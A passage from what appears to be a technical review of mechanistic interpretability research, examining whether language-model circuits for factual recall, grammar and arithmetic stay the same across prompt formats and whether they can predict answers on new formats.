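High faithfulness on a dataset doesn't show that the model handles every prompt in it the same way. A circuit found on a mixture of subject-first, relation-first and question-answer prompts could have a faithfulness of 0.9 on each format even if the model recalled a country's capital differently in each. Many studies of recall pool templates in this way, so their circuits summarize the components involved well but are poor evidence that the model recalls facts the same way across templates.

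Mixing does not always have this effect. With the simpler EAP method, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured arithmetic.

To detect mixtures, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges scored highest on each one, without using the variant labels. In all seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the groups largely matched the variants. For the remaining pairs, circuits from these groups did not consistently show clearer structure than circuits from random groups. Applied to recall, the method could show whether prompts about capitals fall into groups by format, by country or by something researchers had not considered, but it would probably miss subtle differences.

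### Two groups of grammar templates

Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division in GPT-2 Small. They studied subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue a phrase such as "The book on the table" with a singular verb and "The books on the table" with a plural one. For 1,000 prompts from many templates, they found a separate circuit for each prompt. The circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

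Mixing templates can't have blurred the result, because the researchers did not average over prompts. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks. But overlap between circuits doesn't show whether a circuit from one group could work on prompts from the other. Wu and colleagues give a single example of such a test. They used a circuit from one prompt to encourage a plural verb on another, but the model came to favor a singular verb.

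The position of the noun that determines the verb could account for such a split. In some templates, like "The authors said the guard", this noun is the last word, so the final position already has its number. In others, like "The author from the villages", the noun comes earlier, and attention has to bring its number to the final position. The same grammatical rule therefore involves different computations. If this explains the two groups, the result is a warning about changes that move the important word more than about rewording in general.

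Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may never find a circuit that covers every wording of a task, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of ways. Their own result is more hopeful, since many templates fell into only two groups. The variety of wordings would be manageable if nearly all of them used one of a few circuits.

### Rewording an instruction

Feldhus and colleagues found much more stable circuits in newer and larger models. They asked five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 27 billion parameters to judge texts, for example by rating the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges from the intact prompt recovered nearly all of the model's judgment. When they reworded the instruction and searched again, the new circuit overlapped the original about as much as circuits found on two halves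 of the same data overlapped each other. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably.

The two studies may differ in their results partly because they changed different things in the prompts. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the texts the model compares or the kind of answer it has to give, whereas the agreement templates differ in their grammar and in which noun matters. The models also differ greatly in size. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Feldhus and colleagues combined many prompts for each circuit, which evens out differences between individual prompts.

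The effect of the labels may be relevant to the question-answer format, because "Q:" and "A:" are labels too. They mark which part of the text is the question and where the answer begins. Adding them to "What is the capital of France?" could therefore change a circuit more than rewording the question would. In the three France prompts, the labels appear together with a change from statement to question, so a comparison would have to vary the two separately.

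Feldhus and colleagues also changed the form of the answer, from a rating to a label such as "Yes" or "No". The circuits for the two forms shared components in the middle and late layers and differed mainly near the end of the model. In Gemma 3 12B on one task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they examined were used for both forms, 9 for the rating only and 5 for the label only.

Feldhus and colleagues then tested whether the shared components carried the same information by copying their activations from a prompt that led to a high rating into one that would normally produce a negative label. In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed the label to positive in at least 99% of cases on three of the five tasks. In Gemma 3 27B, it did so in 96.8% of cases for sentence similarity but 0.7% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute the failures to the last stage, which doesn't use the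 copied activations, but acknowledge that the shared components might instead encode the judgment differently for each form of answer. Under either explanation, two formats can use the same components even when activations copied from one don't change the answer in the other.

The answer to all three France prompts is "Paris", so their circuits are less likely to diverge at the end. The comparison is closer to Elhelo and colleagues' verification format, in which the model has to use its knowledge of the capital to answer "True" or "False".

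### When low overlap means a different mechanism

Low overlap can have harmless causes. One is sampling, which the same-format baseline measures. Another is the cutoff. If hundreds of edges have nearly equal scores around the 5% mark, small changes in the prompts determine which of them are included, although none of them matters much.

The third cause is interchangeable components, which are plausible because Hochman and colleagues found alternative paths for recall. Suppose two heads can each supply "Paris", and either one is enough. A slight difference between formats may put the first head in one circuit and the second in the other. The circuits would then differ, but each would work on both formats. Feldhus and colleagues describe something similar in their larger models, where circuits from different halves of the data contained mostly the same components but different top edges. They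 think these models send the judgment along several equivalent paths.

Transfer helps to tell these cases apart.

| Overlap compared with the same-format baseline | Transfer | Most plausible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Both ways | No sign of a different mechanism |
| Lower | Both ways | Interchangeable components or edges near the cutoff |
| Lower | One way | One format needs additional components, or one circuit is incomplete |
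| Lower | Neither way | Different mechanisms, at least in part |
| Similar | Neither way | A few unshared edges are essential, or shared components work differently |

Llama's arithmetic circuits come close to the second row, since they overlap much less than the baseline but transfer almost completely. Overlap alone is not enough to predict this transfer. Across Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. The median was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred neither way, but even those circuits shared about 62% of their edges.

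If each format's circuit fails on the other format, that is good evidence of a difference only when both circuits work well on their own formats and the failure persists in larger circuits. A circuit with 5% of the edges may fail on a new format because it lacks a few edges that rank just below the cutoff. If a circuit with 7% of the edges works on both, the formats probably differ in how much they use the same components. If much larger circuits still fail, separate mechanisms are more likely.

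Faithfulness tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. To test whether the edges found only in the subject-first circuit are necessary, researchers could disable them and measure recall in both formats. If recall drops only in the subject-first format, only that format depends on them. If recall drops in neither, other edges can replace them, and the low overlap is weak evidence about how the model works.

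High overlap can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues examined models trained to use few nonzero parameters in the hope of making circuits simpler. With fewer nonzero parameters, circuits for different templates of a task overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. This suggests that the models were reusing the same parts for many purposes and had not necessarily merged the templates into one procedure. A comparison between recall formats should therefore include an unrelated task as well as a same-format baseline.

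### Paraphrases of facts

*Beyond Patching* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) is the study closest to factual recall. It covers twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, including a famous person's citizenship, a person's profession and the country a capital belongs to. Each task has 100 examples with five paraphrases each. The paraphrases for citizenship include "On legal documents, [name] was a citizen of" and "It is widely held that [name] was a citizen of".

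The method ranks components without using corrupted prompts. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's performance on a prompt, and averages these gradients over the five paraphrases. It then finds a few directions that account for most of the variation across the 100 examples, and ranks each attention head and MLP matrix by how much it contributes to them. This assumes that what the paraphrases have in common belongs to the task and that the differences between them are noise.

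Zhang and colleagues checked how much the wording affects the gradients with the ratio

average distance between paraphrases of one example / average distance between different examples

In GPT-2 Small, the ratio was 0.29 for both citizenship and profession and 0.21 for capitals. Rephrasing a prompt about one person thus changed the gradients much less than switching to another person. The signs of the gradients also agreed across paraphrases more often than chance. Citizenship and profession scored about 0.71 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and random signs would average 0.375.

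Based on these numbers, the paraphrases seem to have much in common, but they may not use the same circuit. All five paraphrases about one person share the name and the correct answer, and either could make the gradients similar. Prompts about different people differ in the name and often in the answer, which increases the distance in the denominator.

The resulting ranking identified heads that matter for citizenship. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of the 10 to 20 highest-ranked of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads with those from a corrupted prompt, this produced almost all of the effect of corrupting every head. The ranking was less efficient for professions, where it took about 20 to 40 heads to reach 80% of the full effect, compared with 5 to 15 for EAP-IG. These results combine all the phrasings, so a head that matters a lot in one phrasing and little in the others may get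 a middling rank.

The study also found a group of at most two components in GPT-2 Small that supports both citizenship and capital prompts but contributes almost nothing to most other tasks. These two relations seem to share a mechanism, but besides both being factual, they both have a country as the answer. Profession prompts did not share these components.

The paraphrases vary little in word order. Zhang and colleagues required each paraphrase to keep the last word of the original, which rules out one cause of differences but also limits how much a sentence can change. Most of their examples name the person before the words for the relation. A few hint at the relation first, as in "By profession, [name] was a", but Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for these or test whether a circuit found on one phrasing works on another. The capital prompts, which have the form "Ashgabat,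 the capital of", also put the subject first.

A first test with this data could divide the profession prompts into those that mention work before the name and those that mention it only afterwards, find a circuit for each group, and test each circuit on the other group. The comparison would be cleaner than most because the prompts share a last word, although a hint such as "by profession" is weaker than stating the whole relation before the name. Faithfulness would still be an average over prompts, so even successful transfer would not show which people's professions the model gets right.

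## Using a circuit to predict answers in a new format

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces answers that the full model has already given. To make a prediction, researchers would have to use a circuit for "The capital of France is" to say which capitals the model will get right in the form "France's capital is" before they see its answers.

Most predictions in interpretability are about interventions, such as how disabling a certain attention head changes the score of "Paris". In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should also predict how a model responds to new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting, so "())("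 satisfies only the first. All the models did almost perfectly on familiar strings, but different models followed different rules on strings where the rules disagreed.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting errors in the familiar strings. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings too. But when the researchers made every head attend evenly to all earlier tokens, models with one type of these heads followed the rule better. That type's attention pattern therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the pattern made the model follow it less well. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a component that seems unimportant in one setting can still matter in another.

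### Arithmetic in digits and in words

The most direct test across formats uses arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in four formats. The models came from six families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt included one solved example in the same format.

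| Format | Example | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 44 + 22 = | 87.4% | | |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

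To find the circuit, they paired each problem with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answer to each. They then calculated

m(z) = log P(answer to the original | z) − log P(answer to the swapped version | z)

where z is the prompt that the model is processing. They rescaled this preference to equal 1 on the original problem and 0 on the swapped one. A gradient gave an estimate of how much each MLP neuron at the final position contributes to the rise from 0 to 1. The 1% of neurons with the highest average contribution on numeric problems form the model's numeric circuit.

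For each verbal problem, they added up the contributions of the neurons in this circuit, a sum they call the loading. A loading of 0.3 means that restoring those neurons alone should recover roughly 30% of the model's preference. Calculating the loading requires the model's own answer to the verbal problem, but not the correct answer. Loading can therefore help flag an answer as probably wrong before anyone checks it, but it can't predict success before the model has seen the new format.

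The verbal formats ranked in the same order by overlap as by accuracy. The English and numeric circuits share about a quarter of their neurons (an overlap of 0.145), compared with about 14% for Spanish and 13% for Italian. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. But with only three verbal formats, the amount of training text in each language could also explain the ranking. Spanish and Italian also have nearly the same overlap, although median accuracy is more than twice as high in Spanish.

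Models with more overlap between their own English and numeric circuits were more accurate in English. The correlation was 0.75, which corresponds to about 56% of the variance in accuracy, but it comes from only 13 models, and stronger models may have both higher accuracy and more overlap.

Predictions for individual problems are more relevant to factual recall. Correct answers had a higher loading than incorrect ones for every model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with medians of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. At the English median, loading accounts for only about 14% of the variance in whether an answer is correct.

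Because loading is an estimate, de Varda and colleagues also ran the intervention. While a model processed the swapped version of a problem, they set the numeric circuit's neurons to their values from the original version. Models were right more often on problems where this restored more of the original preference. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much higher than for random neurons.

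### Why failure is easier to predict than success

Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low and rose when loading was high, but many high-loading answers were still wrong. A model might use its numeric circuit on "forty-four plus twenty-two" and still misread a number or fail to put the result into words. The invented counts below show how this can make low loading a more reliable predictor of wrong answers than high loading is of correct ones.

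| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit engaged | 110 | 40 |
| Circuit not engaged | 2 | 48 |

Predicting failure is correct for 48 (96%) of the 50 problems where the model doesn't engage the circuit. Predicting success is correct for 110 (73%) of the other 150.

Some of this asymmetry comes from how hard the verbal formats are. The median model got about 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time without any circuit. The English results are more informative, because the median model solved more than a third of those problems. De Varda and colleagues also report that the outcome becomes less certain as loading rises. This is partly arithmetic, since a yes-or-no outcome is most uncertain at 50%, so uncertainty must grow as accuracy rises from zero toward 50%.

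The circuit has to come from problems that the model solves. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit from 1,600 correctly answered numeric problems predicted verbal answers with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38. A circuit from 400 wrongly answered problems had correlations of only −0.05 to 0.11, though the smaller sample may explain some of the difference. When the researchers chose problems so that accuracy was 80% in every format, each format's circuit predicted correctness in all the others. Numeric problems are therefore convenient to start with mainly because models usually get them right.

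### Comparing the circuit with confidence

A circuit is only worth finding for this purpose if it predicts answers better than simpler methods do. De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four simpler predictors in Llama 3.1 8B. Two were probes, which are classifiers trained on the model's internal states to recognize correct answers to numeric problems. The other two measured the model's confidence, one by the probability of its answer and the other by the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens.

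Loading explained at least as much of the variance in correctness as either probe, but entropy explained more than loading in all three formats. Entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variance in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian, compared with 11.0%, 5.3% and 6.0% for loading. Loading still added information in every format after the researchers accounted for the other predictors. Anyone who only wants to know which answers to distrust would do better to start with entropy, which needs just one ordinary run of the model.

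### Circuit stability and groups of problems

An earlier attempt to connect circuits with performance comes from Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. Sun does not cut a circuit off at a fixed number of edges, but gives every edge a score:

c(e) = average of [ L(model without edge e) − L(full model) ]

where L measures performance. Two groups of problems have similar circuits if they rank the edges in a similar order, which Sun measures with Spearman's rank correlation. For example, if three edges rank 1, 2, 3 in one group and 1, 3, 2 in another, the correlation is 0.5. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between its groups is high.

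Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and compared Gemma-2-2B's circuits for each group. With a cutoff of 0.6, the groups formed about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from those with a longer second number. Accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% between the two orders, even though swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum, just as swapping subject and relation in a question about a capital doesn't change the answer.

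A second experiment shows why a difference between circuits doesn't always predict failure. The language model Phi-1.5 used different circuits for logical expressions with and without parentheses. Adding parentheses lowered accuracy by 40% for expressions containing only "not", but accuracy stayed stable for expressions that also contained "and", even though the circuits still differed. Sun points out that parentheses can change the value of an expression with "and", so a capable model should process the two versions differently.

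Researchers therefore need to know whether two formats call for the same computation before they can predict failure from a difference in circuits. In factual recall, the causal mask means that the circuits for different word orders will always differ somewhat, so low similarity would not be enough to predict a wrong answer.

Sun also measured circuits and accuracy on the same groups and compared them afterwards. The results link circuits to average performance, but Sun didn't test predictions about individual problems or about a format that wasn't used to find the circuit.

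### What a shared core can predict

In Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, the aim is to find a circuit for a single prompt. Edge scores from one prompt are noisy, so Wu and Barez also calculate scores from nine paraphrases. They build a circuit from each of the ten sets of scores, test all ten circuits on the original prompt and keep the best. They measure success with a version of faithfulness that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes a circuit for overshooting the full model as well as for falling short:

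score = 1 − min( |m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(corrupted)|, 1 )

Here m(G) and m(C) are again the results for the full model and the circuit, and m(corrupted) is the full model's result on the corrupted prompt. On multiple-choice exam questions, the best circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model's edges) scored about 0.6 on average in Llama 3.2 1B. With scores from the original prompt alone, circuits needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same result.

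Wu and Barez also checked whether the different circuits share any edges. For one indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 Small, they compared seven circuits of 500 edges each. One came from scores averaged over 1,000 prompts, one from the prompt itself and five from its "paraphrases". All seven contained the same 66 edges, whereas seven random sets of this size would almost never have even one edge in common. However, the paraphrases were other prompts from the same dataset, with different names and settings. The 66 edges are therefore stronger evidence of what different examples of a task share than of what stays the same when someone rewords a question.

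If the core is necessary for the task, disabling it should make the model fail on all these prompts. Predicting which prompts the model will get right is harder, because the activity of the core's 66 edges then has to differ between right and wrong answers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs shared a large core across examples, but the core was not specific to the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific but varied from one example to the next.

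Choosing the best of ten circuits can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Suppose each circuit has a 10% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.1. The average score is 0.18, but the best of ten independent circuits averages about 0.62. Luck does not explain Wu and Barez's whole result, since in their controls the best of ten random circuits on astronomy questions stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. But adding random noise to the original edge scores also produced some small, faithful circuits, so part of the benefit may come from having several attempts.

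The paper also uses the same prompt to choose the winning circuit and to report its score. Choosing the circuit on some wordings and scoring it on another would be a fairer test of generalization. The scores of the nine rejected circuits would also be useful, because if most of them fail on the original prompt, the method depends heavily on which wording researchers happen to use.

### The closest test with facts

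*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest precedent for factual recall. In one of its tasks, Llama 3 8B Instruct has to name the country a city is in. The prompt is a structured list that gives one city with its country, then a second city with its country missing.

Huang and colleagues located the part of the hidden state at the second city's last token that controls which country the model names. To judge an answer to a new prompt, they copied this part of the state from the new prompt into prompts in the original format that the model had answered correctly. If the model then named the same country as it had for the new prompt, they took this as a sign that the answer was correct.

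Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. In one test, the new prompts had two examples from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy hardly changed, and the copying method scored 0.932 against 0.933 for the best confidence measure. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored only 0.739, but the copying method still scored 0.931. An internal mechanism can therefore predict correct answers better than confidence does when a change of prompt makes confidence misleading.

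The new prompts changed the examples or the language of the template, but none changed the word order or turned the list into a question. The list format favors this method, because the label "country" appears in the example before the model reaches the second city. In a bare subject-first prompt, the same method might predict failure when the model just extracts the answer later.

### A test for factual recall

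A direct test would use the same facts in subject-first, relation-first and question-answer prompts. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose facts that the model recalls in some formats but not in others. Well-known capitals such as Paris would leave little to predict.
2. Find a circuit on relation-first prompts with half of the facts. Fix its components, the measure of engagement and the cutoff for predicting success.
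3. Run the other half in the relation-first format only, and record a prediction for each fact in the other two formats.
4. Run those two formats and score the predictions.
5. Compare them with predictions based on whether the model was right in the original format, how confident it was and how often the fact appears in training text.

In a less strict version, researchers could inspect the model's internal states in the new formats before recording their predictions, but could check its answers only afterward. The circuit's predictions would then also have to be compared with predictions based on the model's confidence in the new format.

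The arithmetic method would need some changes for factual recall. De Varda and colleagues kept the numbers and swapped the operation, which corresponds to replacing "capital" with "currency". Researchers would also need prompt pairs that change the country. They would have to examine more than the MLP neurons at the final position, since attention heads and processing at the subject's position may contribute much to the answer.

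The fine-tuned models of Jang and colleagues would make a demanding test case. Their five-format model recalled nearly every new capital after "The capital of X is" but few after "X's capital is", so anyone predicting from accuracy in the original format would wrongly expect success for most of them. A circuit that could identify the roughly 50 of 300 capitals that the model still recalls in the possessive format would clearly improve on that prediction.

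No known study carries out this test on factual recall. The existing studies each cover part of it.

| Study | What it predicts | Needs internal states from the new prompts? | Compared with simpler predictors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Average accuracy on groups of problems | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Which rule a model follows | No | Yes, with training settings |
| de Varda and colleagues | Individual arithmetic answers | Yes | Yes, with confidence and probes |
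| Huang and colleagues | Individual answers, including facts | Yes | Yes, with confidence and probes |

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition that offers one way to keep predictions separate from results. Entrants write programs that predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level math problem will also solve altered versions of it. The organizers run these programs on 30 unpublished problems. In a trial with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence would probably be a strong baseline in a test of factual recall too.

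### What a failed prediction would mean

If a circuit found using relation-first prompts predicts the model's answers to subject-first prompts no better than chance, it could still explain well how the model answers relation-first prompts. The failure would count against the broader claim that the circuit explains how the model recalls capitals whatever the question format.

Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to check the circuit's predictions on new facts in the original format. If those predictions also fail, the measure of engagement may be too noisy to test anything. If they hold and only the predictions on subject-first prompts fail, the change of format is the likely cause.

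If the circuit's activity predicts that the model will fail but the model answers correctly, the model must have another way to reach the answer, or the measure has missed the circuit's activity. Many such errors would be strong evidence that the explanation is incomplete. If the circuit's activity predicts success but the model answers incorrectly, the circuit may have worked while some other step failed.

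The circuit could also predict well without improving on predictions from the model's confidence alone. It might then reflect only how well the model has learned each fact, which would be weak evidence that the formats share a mechanism. Even a clear success would not prove that the circuit produces the answers, since some of the attention heads that predicted a rule in Li and colleagues' study worked against that rule.

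People can phrase a request in far more ways than researchers can test. Anyone who uses a circuit to judge how the model will behave on untested prompts is relying on the circuit's predictions, even if it is faithful on the tested ones. If those predictions fail for a new format, the only safe way to learn how the model behaves in that format is to test it directly.
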